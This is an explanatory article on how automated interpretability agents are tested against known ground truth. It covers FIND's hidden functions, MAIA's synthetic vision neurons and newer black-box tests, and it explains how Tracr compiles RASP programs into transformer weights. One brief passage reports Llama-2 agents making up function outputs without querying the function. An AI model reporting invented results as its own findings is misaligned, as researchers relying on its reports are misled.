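# Compiled transformers and synthetic functions as ground truth for automated interpretability agents

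## Why explanations of neural networks are hard to grade

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does well on its task. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the method the network ends up using, and the finished weights carry no labels. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

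Explaining neural networks by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give parts of the work to language models. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments on another system and writes an explanation of it. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network, so the agent's explanation is hard to grade. Researchers therefore also build functions and networks whose workings they fix in advance. The correct answer used to grade an explanation is called the ground truth.

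### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run from hundreds of entries in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

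h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream before the layer and h″ is the stream after it. Since layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus the contribution of each part of the network, and an investigator can separate these contributions. Researchers say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream, by which they mean multiplication by a matrix. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream works as a kind of memory.

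Attention heads and MLP layers add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted average of what it reads from them, and adds that average to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, passing the vector through a row of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Each attention head or MLP layer counts as one component. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

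### Features, circuits and superposition

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, and most explanations describe them in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. For example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at particular angles. A circuit is the set of components and the connections between them that carries out a given task.

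A well-studied circuit in small language models completes repeated text. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how two attention heads do this. An early head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". A later head, working at the second B, attends to the position with that information and raises the score of C.

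Many neurons serve several unrelated functions. One that Olah and colleagues examined responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found that it was not detecting something these images share. A neuron or other component like this is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are in effect 25 connections sharing one weight.

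A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that features share directions and interfere. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis for the polysemantic neurons of large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, since such neurons can also form when there is room for every feature.

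### Experiments an investigator can run

The easiest experiments observe the network without changing it. An investigator can print a head's attention pattern, the table of weights that shows which tokens it draws on at each position. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, which gives a picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there. This picture can be misleading because the method assumes that the middle layers store information in the format the last layer uses. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the method fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it works, it shows only what can be decoded from the stream, which later layers may not use.

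To find out what the network uses, investigators have to change something and see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching is more selective. The investigator runs the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap, but it starts from a specific hypothesis about what the swapped activations represent. The investigator uses the hypothesis to predict the new output, then checks whether the network produces it.

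Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, use a task called frac_prevs, in which a two-layer transformer outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input c, x, a, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Two different two-step programs could do this task. One marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. The other keeps a running count of the x's and divides it by the number of tokens so far. Both programs give the same outputs for every possible input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them.

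Suppose an investigator has found where the network stores the intermediate value. Setting it to zero everywhere gives the outputs 0, 0, 0 under both programs, which shows only that the value matters. An interchange intervention is more informative. The investigator runs the network on c, x, a, but at the first position inserts the intermediate value from a run on x, x, a, which is 1 under either program.

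| Program | Intermediate values for c, x, a | Outputs | Intermediate values after the swap | Outputs after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, then average | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2/3 |
| Count, then divide | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |

If the network marks and averages, the inserted 1 feeds into every later average and all three outputs change. If it counts, the later positions already hold their own totals, and only the first output changes. One agent that Khan and colleagues studied designed nearly the same test for this task. It guessed that the first MLP layer detects the letter x and planned to swap that layer's activations between x tokens and other tokens, in both directions, to see whether the outputs shifted as if the letters had changed.

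Intervention results can also be misleading. Networks often contain redundant components, so ablating one may change very little because another performs the same function. A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that a component has no role.

### What an interpretability agent does

Early automated methods left the choice of experiments to people. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), describes a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. GPT-4 received passages of text with the activations of one neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score was mostly the correlation between predicted and real values. MAIA, a later system for vision models, could generate or edit images, measure how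 strongly a neuron responded, and choose its next images based on the results.

Agents that work on circuits follow the same cycle of observing, guessing and testing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. In each round, the agent analyzes the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and specifies the next experiments with a reason for each. It can write new prompts for these experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component before settling on a description.

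HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, separates the stages more strictly. It first plans and runs measurements, then states one hypothesis, then writes code for an intervention that could refute it. A refuted hypothesis is added to the agent's instructions for the next attempt. After three failed attempts, the agent keeps its latest guess as a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component, so some descriptions that reach a grader have never passed a test.

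Both agents start from a circuit that someone else has already found. Circuit localization, which means finding the components that belong to a circuit, is now largely automatic. One family of algorithms deletes connections one at a time and checks whether the behavior remains. Circuit explanation means saying what each component does. For frac_prevs, localization identifies the first MLP layer and one attention head in the next layer. Explanation must add that the MLP layer marks each x and the head averages the marks.

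A circuit, which is a list of components, is much easier to check than a sentence about those components. Investigators can ablate the circuit to test whether it is necessary for the behavior, or ablate everything else to test whether it is sufficient. A circuit seldom accounts for all of the behavior (Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60–80% of the variation), but both tests measure the network directly and produce a number. No comparable procedure scores an explanation written in English.

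### A test without an answer key

One way to grade an explanation is to compare it with what human experts wrote about the same component. Haklay and colleagues tried this on six published circuit analyses and came to distrust it. A previous study had labeled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. It is hard to say whether the agent or the experts were wrong, because the published label may be too generous, or the head may behave differently outside the original task.

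Published answers are also in language models' training data. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.1 could list the components of the best-known circuit in the literature and describe what each one does without running any experiments. A match with the experts' answer may therefore reflect memorization. There is also often more than one acceptable answer, because two correct explanations can describe a component at different levels of detail.

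Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts activations does not require experts. Atkinson and Feucht relay the objections that a description can predict when a neuron is active without anyone having tested how the neuron affects the output, and that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague. Barez and colleagues see a broader version of this problem across the field, where researchers often show that an explanation makes sense to people but pay less attention to whether it is true of the network. This rewards persuasive explanations, which language models write very easily.

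Olah and colleagues used a more demanding check in 2020. They explained how their image classifier detects curves, then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow that explanation. The new circuit behaved much like the original. Later work reverses this procedure. The designer chooses a mechanism, builds a test object that implements it, and asks whether an agent can work out the mechanism.

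The simplest such objects are functions that an agent can query but not inspect. In the benchmark FIND, for instance, an agent sends inputs to a hidden function, looks at the outputs and describes what the function does. Whoever wrote the function knows the answer, but that answer covers only behavior. If the hidden function were frac_prevs, an agent that said "it counts the x's and divides" and one that said "it marks the x's and averages" would both deserve full marks, however the code was written.

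To grade claims about a network's mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a readable program directly into the weights of a transformer. Other researchers train a network under constraints that force it to use a chosen circuit. Khan and colleagues labeled all 163 components of 84 such circuits. When the mechanism is known, a grader can tell that "it counts the x's and divides" is wrong for a network that marks the x's and averages the marks, even though the explanation predicts every output correctly.

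The program a network was compiled from is a reliable answer key only if the network runs the intended mechanism, and correct outputs do not guarantee that. Lindner and colleagues took a compiled network that sorts tokens and used training to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same intermediate results. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible target position, but the compressed one appeared to encode the position as a number in a single dimension. A grader who relied on the original program would mark a correct account of that step as wrong.

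## Synthetic functions that agents probe from outside

Hidden functions are the easiest test objects to grade because the score doesn't depend on internal steps, which caused the trouble with the compressed sorting network.

### The first sets

Invented functions avoid a problem with real neurons, which is that a low score for a description is hard to interpret. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for one layer, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or there may be no short description to find. A neuron can represent many concepts at once, or a concept that people have no word for, according to OpenAI's web page of the same title. An invented neuron is sure to have a short correct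 description. Bills and colleagues made 19 puzzles about such neurons and had a person solve them for comparison.

In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built 54 synthetic modules, each of which takes a text and returns a number. Each module is based on a key phrase, such as "definition". A language model turns the phrase and the input text into vectors that represent their meanings, and the module returns a higher number the closer the two vectors are. The explanation method searches a collection of texts for the short passages that produce the highest outputs and has a language model summarize what they share. It recovered 88% of the key phrases. Some misses were too general, such as "language" for a module that responded to ungrammatical text. When Singh and colleagues restricted the collection or added a lot of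 noise to the outputs, the rate fell to about 67%. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even these figures are too high, because the passages came from the same dataset as the key phrases, so good examples were always available.

### How FIND is built

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a much larger set of functions for agents that choose their own inputs, with 1,000 on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and 275 on words.

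The numeric functions start from standard formulas such as lines, sine waves, square roots and absolute values, with random scales and offsets. The designers then complicated some of them in ways meant to resemble real networks:

- Composition: 15% of the functions add or multiply two formulas.
- Noise: 15% of the basic formulas return an output with a random error, drawn from one of three distributions.
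- Corruption: 15% of the basic formulas behave normally on only part of their range. Elsewhere they return numbers very close to the function's overall average. The corrupted part can be a stretch 5 to 20 units long, and the agent has to report where it begins and ends.
- Approximation: for 15% of the functions, the designers trained a small two-layer network on 10,000 points from the formula. The agent then queries the network instead of the formula.

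The string functions perform operations such as reversing a word, capitalizing it or replacing a letter. About 70% of them chain such operations. One replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the result, so "apple" becomes "flppa".

The word functions stand in for parts of a language model. All of them run on Vicuna-13B, a small open model that follows a hidden instruction. For an "entity" function, the instruction is to answer 1 if the input word relates to some concept, such as plants and botany, and 0 if it does not. The agent sees neither answer. It gets Vicuna's relative confidence in the 1:

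s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. There are 140 functions for single concepts and 60 that respond to either of two concepts, in imitation of a polysemantic neuron. The other 75 are "relation" functions, which map one thing to another, as in country to capital. Two thirds of these have an exception built in, for instance that every country in South America gives "undefined".

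The official answer for a word function is the instruction given to Vicuna, but the agent can observe only Vicuna's outputs. The outputs usually match the instruction. Words that people had listed as related to a concept scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words 0.08, and Vicuna applied the relations correctly 91% of the time. But Vicuna does much worse on some functions. For "hiking", the related words scored only 0.38. For the odd concept "the relationship of an element to its class", unrelated words scored 0.71 and related ones 0.89, so an agent could fail on that function because Vicuna carries it out poorly.

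### How FIND is scored

For numeric functions, the agent writes code that is supposed to reproduce the hidden function. The score compares the hidden function f with the agent's version g over the range from −128 to 128:

normalized error = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

E is the average over inputs. The division puts functions with large and small outputs on the same scale. Any error below 0.1 counts as a success. For string functions, the grader runs the agent's code on ten test strings and checks for exact matches.

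Descriptions in English need another method. Schwettmann and colleagues use what they call a unit test, in which a language model reads the agent's description and picks the matching input-output pair from three options. One pair comes from the hidden function and two from other functions of the same type. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the grader should choose Germany → Berlin over Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For entity functions, the grader picks the word that fits the concept from three words. Each function gets ten questions. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so an uninformative description would score about 0.33.

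The grader is a version of Vicuna fine-tuned for this task. Given the official descriptions, it picks the right pair 96% of the time for string functions and at least 98% of the time for word functions. Its training data included official descriptions of the same functions, so these figures are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem. A comparison with people is better evidence. Paid workers answered the same questions about GPT-4's descriptions of a sample of word functions, and their scores ranked the functions in nearly the same order as the grader's (a rank correlation of about 0.9).

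### Two investigations by GPT-4

One of the numeric functions is

f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7))

The tanh function is a smooth step, so f stays at 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and stays at 0.7 after that. GPT-4 began sensibly. It tried both ends of the range and the middle, saw that the output was high on one side and low on the other, and then queried every whole number from −50 to 50 to find where the change happened. The results showed the drop clearly, but GPT-4 reported that it lay between −6 and 0 and that the output there was somewhat noisy. The function has no noise. The code GPT-4 wrote disagrees with its own measurements:

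| x | Output GPT-4 measured | Output of GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

This code still passes under the formula above, because the mistake affects only about 12 of the 256 units in the range and the normalized error is about 0.04. The explanation counts as successful, but it would give the wrong answer to a scientist who wanted to know where the function switches.

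GPT-4 did better on an entity function for "road transport". Among its first six words, "car" scored 0.98 and everything else scored close to zero. It then tried more vehicles: "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13, while "airplane" and "boat" scored almost nothing. After a last round with "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54) and some craft that travel by air, sea or space, it concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is close, although it includes trains, which scored low. But GPT-4 had not tried "highway" or "traffic", so it had no evidence that the concept was limited to vehicles. A unit test would hardly distinguish "ground transportation vehicles" from "road transport", because "bus" is easy to pick out from two unrelated words with either description.

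### What the agents scored

Schwettmann and colleagues tested four models. On the word functions, they also varied how the investigation started. In one condition, the agent searched on its own. In another, it received the function's outputs on ten inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and had to write its description from those outputs alone. In the third, it started with the same ten inputs and could then run further experiments.

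| Function and measure | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| String, code | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| String, unit test | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Entities, own search | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Entities, given inputs only | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Entities, given inputs and own search | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
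| Relations, own search | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Relations, given inputs only | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Relations, given inputs and own search | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The Llama-2 models often made up a function's outputs without calling it, and many of their scores were at chance level. GPT-4 was the best agent throughout, but by the paper's overall count it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

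On strings, GPT-4's code reproduced the function 23% of the time, while its descriptions of the same functions scored 0.82. Guessing accounts for a small part of this gap. If the grader can answer a share k of the questions from the description and guesses on the rest, the score is s = k + (1 − k)/3, so k = (3s − 1)/2. With a score of 0.82, the descriptions were enough to answer about 73% of the questions. By the same formula, GPT-4's 0.56 on entities corresponds to only 34%.

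The rest of the gap comes mostly from vague descriptions. For the function that turns "apple" into "flppa", an agent might report only that it reverses the word. Code based on that description would return "elppa" and fail, but a grader who reads it can still see that "flppa" fits better than "APPLE". Exact matching can also fail an agent that understands the function but makes a slip in its code. I would trust neither number as a measure of understanding, but the unit-test score is easier to misread, because a reader could take 0.82 to mean that the agent knows what the function does.

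Having the grader compare the two descriptions directly does not help. When Schwettmann and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, it classified "transportation" and "road transportation" as descriptions of the same function.

### Narrow concepts and small exceptions

GPT-4's score on entities rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it was given ten starting words, two of them related to the concept. Without such a list, an agent tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". These are a reasonable start for "road transport", but if the concept is *The New York Times* or arachnids, every output is close to zero and the agent has nothing to follow up. The two related words solve nearly all of this problem, because GPT-4 scored 0.89 whether or not it could run experiments afterwards. On relations, running experiments raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

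Exceptions are hard to find for a similar reason. An agent that tries France, Japan and Egypt, and gets three capitals, has no evidence that the function behaves differently for South American countries. The agents almost always described the relation as if it had no exception.

The scoring did little to penalize descriptions that left out the exception. Only two of the ten unit-test questions for such a function come from the exceptional region, so these descriptions can still get at least eight right. Descriptions of relations with exceptions scored slightly higher than those of relations without them. Numeric code can pass in the same way. If the hidden function is |x|, except between 0 and 20, where it returns its average value of 64, code that returns |x| everywhere has a normalized error of about 0.04.

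### MAIA and synthetic vision neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) applied the same idea to images. Its agent, MAIA, is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA writes short programs that call image tools, one of which finds the 15 images in a large dataset that activate a neuron most strongly. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe some images without access to MAIA's hypotheses.

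To get neurons with known answers, the researchers built 85 synthetic ones from two existing image models, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names and a second model that outlines it. A synthetic neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the neuron's concept is in the picture. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts came from labels that people had written for real neurons, limited to those simple enough for the detector to recognize.

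Human judges then saw a neuron's official label next to two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time over one from MILAN, an older method that labels a fixed set of images without running experiments. Against human experts who had used the same tools, MAIA won 53% of the time, which is close to a draw. The experts beat MILAN 83% of the time, but they described only a quarter of the neurons, so the comparisons may not cover the same ones. These percentages don't measure how many descriptions were correct, because judges had to choose one even when both were wrong.

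MAIA also described 300 neurons in three trained vision models (ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP), where nobody has an official label. Here Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether the descriptions predicted what the neuron does:

1. GPT-4 reads the descriptions by MAIA, MILAN and an expert, and for each one it writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not.
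2. Another copy of GPT-4 looks at all 42 prompts and picks, for each description, the seven that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
3. An image generator makes the pictures, and the researchers measure how strongly the neuron responds to them.

A good description should pick out images with high activations. On this measure, MAIA did better than MILAN in all three models and often about as well as the experts. The result on the synthetic neurons was much the same, so success on those neurons did carry over to trained ones on this measure. However, the measure can miss behavior that none of the descriptions mention, because every prompt comes from one of them. If a neuron responds to trains and instruments but all three descriptions mention only trains, there will probably be no picture of an instrument, and none of the descriptions will lose points for the omission.

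An experiment with a practical goal gives some independent support. It used a network trained to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually had its own kind of background. When the backgrounds changed, the network's accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA examined 50 neurons from the last layer and chose 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier using only those 22 reached 83.7%. A standard statistical method that chose 22 neurons using the same biased data reached 75.7%, so MAIA must have been right about many of the neurons it examined.

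MAIA still needed supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it sometimes looked for evidence to confirm its first guess, or drew conclusions from very few images. Its image tools sometimes failed to make the edits it requested, and a better image generator improved its results. MAIA did best when it could look up strongly activating images and also generate new ones, much as GPT-4 did best on FIND's relations when given some inputs to start from.

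### Newer hidden-function tests

GPT-4's results on FIND are three years old, and researchers have mostly tested newer models on other sets of functions, some of which are now easy. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a protocol in which a model decides at each turn whether to query a black box, test its hypothesis or stop. Some of the hidden programs turn a list of whole numbers into a single number. When *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro on 80 of these programs, the model got a perfect score on 87.5% of them.

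Models do worse on more varied functions. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 96 hidden functions in six kinds of task. OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six. Its accuracy was over 70% on most of the easy functions, but its average fell below 40% on some of the hard ones.

Ashok and colleagues built a harder test, called PAU, from 741 ordinary Python functions with their names removed. The agent starts with two example calls. It then proposes an input, sees the output, revises its hypothesis and decides whether to continue. A language model rates the final description from 1 to 5. The best agent, Claude-4-Opus, scored 2 or lower on more than 45% of the functions. On about a quarter of the functions, even the best answer from any model fell short, though graduate-level computer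 scientists could work out some of these through the same kind of interaction. None of the tested models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, so the current failure rate may well be lower. The 45% is not comparable with GPT-4's 48% on FIND, because the functions and the grading are different.

To check the ratings, Ashok and colleagues had a separate coding model turn each description back into Python, then compared the code's outputs with those of the hidden function. The same two models led on this measure. But the coding model matched only 73% of outputs even when it worked from the official description, so an agent can lose points because of the coding model's errors.

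For most of the models, querying the function gave no significant improvement over guessing from the two examples, and the stronger models improved only a little. Ashok and colleagues had another AI agent sort the failures of the three strongest models, and it attributed 48.7% to insufficient exploration. These agents kept trying ordinary inputs and seldom looked for one that might prove them wrong. In another 43.3% of failures, the agent settled on a hypothesis that its own data contradicted. For example, one function returns True only if a capital letter follows a lowercase one. Claude-4-Opus concluded that it checks for at least one capital letter, even though "ABC" had returned False. GPT-4 had made the same kind of mistake with the tanh function.

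Training can reduce the problem somewhat. Ashok and colleagues trained small models with rewards from a critic that had the correct description and could judge whether an input was a useful test or whether the agent was stopping too early. The trained models explored more, and one with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-5-mini.

Another remedy is to have an algorithm choose the inputs instead of the language model. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) have the model write many candidate programs, which the algorithm runs on a sample of inputs. The algorithm then queries the function on the input expected to narrow down the candidates most, discards every program that gave the wrong output, and repeats until one behavior holds more than half of the remaining weight. They tested the method on CodeARC, a collection of 1,114 Python functions,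 with six small open models. Starting from ten examples, the models solved between 11% and 30% of the functions on their own and between 18% and 42% with the algorithm, although one of the six did worse with it. Overconfidence again limits the method, because the leading behavior among a model's initial candidates is correct much less often than their agreement suggests.

All of these tests let the agent choose the function's inputs, which an investigator cannot always do. In *RevengeBench* (2026), the hidden program is a strategy for playing a game. The agent can watch the strategy play or can write an opponent for it, but cannot directly place it in a chosen situation. Similarly, an agent studying a component deep inside a network can choose the network's input text, but cannot choose the vector that reaches the component unless it intervenes.

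### What outputs cannot show

Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of outputs, as Chan and Cotterell note. A description that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes m random tests with probability (1 − ε)^m. An exception that affects 5% of inputs therefore goes undetected in ten random tests about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 tests to bring that below 5%. Better-chosen inputs can reduce the number of tests needed, and with enough of them an agent can become very sure of what a function does.

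No number of queries will reveal how a function computes its output, as with the two programs for frac_prevs. Similarly, some of FIND's numeric functions are formulas and others are small neural networks trained to imitate formulas. An agent that reports "absolute value" is right about both the formula and the network that imitates it, although the network may compute the value by adding the outputs of many neurons. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm deliberately treats programs as equivalent when they agree on the sampled inputs. That suits someone who wants working code, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain how those programs differ.

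The limit applies to real neurons too. A neuron that responds to periods might help capitalize the next word or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used interventions to test GPT-4's existing descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, treating each one as a claim that the network uses the neuron to represent the concept described. Even the neurons with the most confident descriptions showed little or no causal effect of that kind.

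Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities FIND tests are necessary for an interpretability agent but not sufficient, since most interpretability research looks inside the network. Agents have to look inside the network in AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark that Khan and colleagues built from their labeled circuits.

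## How a program is compiled into a transformer

Tracr is a compiler that translates human-readable programs, written in a small language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. It calculates these weights from the program, without any training.

### The RASP language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, so that people could describe a transformer's computation without writing out matrices. Every value in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with one row and one column per position. The functions that produce the sequences are called sequence operations. The simplest are "tokens", which returns the input itself, and "indices", which returns the positions, counted from 0. A programmer builds everything else by combining operations, and each kind of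 operation corresponds to a part of a transformer:

| RASP | What it does | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
| tokens, indices | Supply the input and the positions | Input embeddings |
| Elementwise operation | Changes the value at each position separately | MLP layer |
| select | Compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition | Attention pattern |
| aggregate | Averages a sequence over the marked positions | The rest of the attention head |

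The table of marks that select produces is called a selector. The program for frac_prevs, the running fraction of tokens that are the letter x, needs one selector and takes three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, x, c, the first line marks each x with a 1 and gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The second line pairs every position with itself and all the positions before it. The third averages the marks over those positions:

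| Position | Token | Positions selected | Marks at those positions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | x | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | c | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 |

RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A programmer can therefore work out from a program how many layers and heads are enough for the task. Weiss and colleagues checked these numbers by training transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. On seven of them, the best network was more than 99.5% accurate. With one layer fewer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

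Sorting was an exception, since networks with one layer fewer still reached 99.0%. Their attention was spread almost evenly over the input, and Weiss and colleagues think they had learned to count how often each token occurs and to work out the sorted sequence from the counts. A RASP program is thus one way for a transformer to do a task, and training may find another. (Researchers have since tried to recover the programs that training does find, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did for small networks.)

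Weiss and colleagues worked out which layer each operation would go in but did not calculate any weights. Tracr, which came two years later, also calculates the weights.

### From the program to the weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It first turns the program into a graph with a node for each operation and an arrow from each operation to any that use its result. In frac_prevs, arrows run from tokens to is_x, from indices to prevs, and from both is_x and prevs to the output.

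In the second step, Tracr lists the values each node could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length before compiling. The variable is_x can only be 0 or 1. If inputs have at most four tokens, the output can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. Tracr builds these lists with simple rules, so they sometimes include values that never occur, but they don't leave out any value that can occur.

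Tracr needs the lists so that it can store each variable in the residual stream in one of two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and a 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number. Variables are categorical unless the programmer specifies otherwise. In frac_prevs, both is_x and the output are numerical because the program has to average the marks.

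In the third step, Tracr translates each node into a block of an MLP or attention layer, using a library of hand-designed blocks. It writes the blocks in an intermediate language called Craft, which Lindner and colleagues compare to the assembly language that ordinary compilers produce before machine code. Craft is a form of linear algebra with named dimensions. For example, a block can be defined as reading from "tokens:x" and writing to "is_x" before Tracr assigns those dimensions to rows and columns of the final matrices.

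MLP blocks with categorical inputs and outputs are lookup tables. For numerical inputs and outputs, Tracr divides the input range into small intervals and assigns an output to each, so the result is approximate. The block for is_x only has to write a 1 where the token is x and a 0 elsewhere.

An attention block needs one matrix to decide where the head attends and another to decide what it copies. For frac_prevs, the first matrix gives a score of 1 to every pair of positions that the selector marks and 0 to every other pair. Tracr then multiplies the scores by 100. A transformer turns scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

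weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

At position 2 in the example, the scores are 100, 100, 100 and 0. The last position gets almost no weight, and the other three get 1/3 each. The second matrix reads is_x from every position and writes the weighted average into the output dimension, which gives (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

A RASP selector may mark no positions, but a head's softmax weights always add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something. Tracr therefore requires an extra token at the beginning of every input. In blocks like this one, the extra token has a score of 50 after the multiplication, while marked positions have 100 and unmarked ones have 0. Nearly all the weight goes to the marked positions if there are any, and to the extra token if there are none.

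The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, and each block must come after every block it depends on. Since frac_prevs averages the marks that is_x produces, is_x goes into the first MLP layer and the average into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the second MLP layer contain no blocks. Finding the smallest network would be a hard optimization problem, so Tracr uses heuristics that give a correct arrangement but sometimes a larger one than necessary.

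The fifth step builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own dimensions, which no other variable may use anywhere in the network. The compiled frac_prevs network in *Tracr* has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, including a dimension for each token and each position, and one called "one" that always contains a 1, which MLP layers use as a constant. The last two hold is_x and the output.

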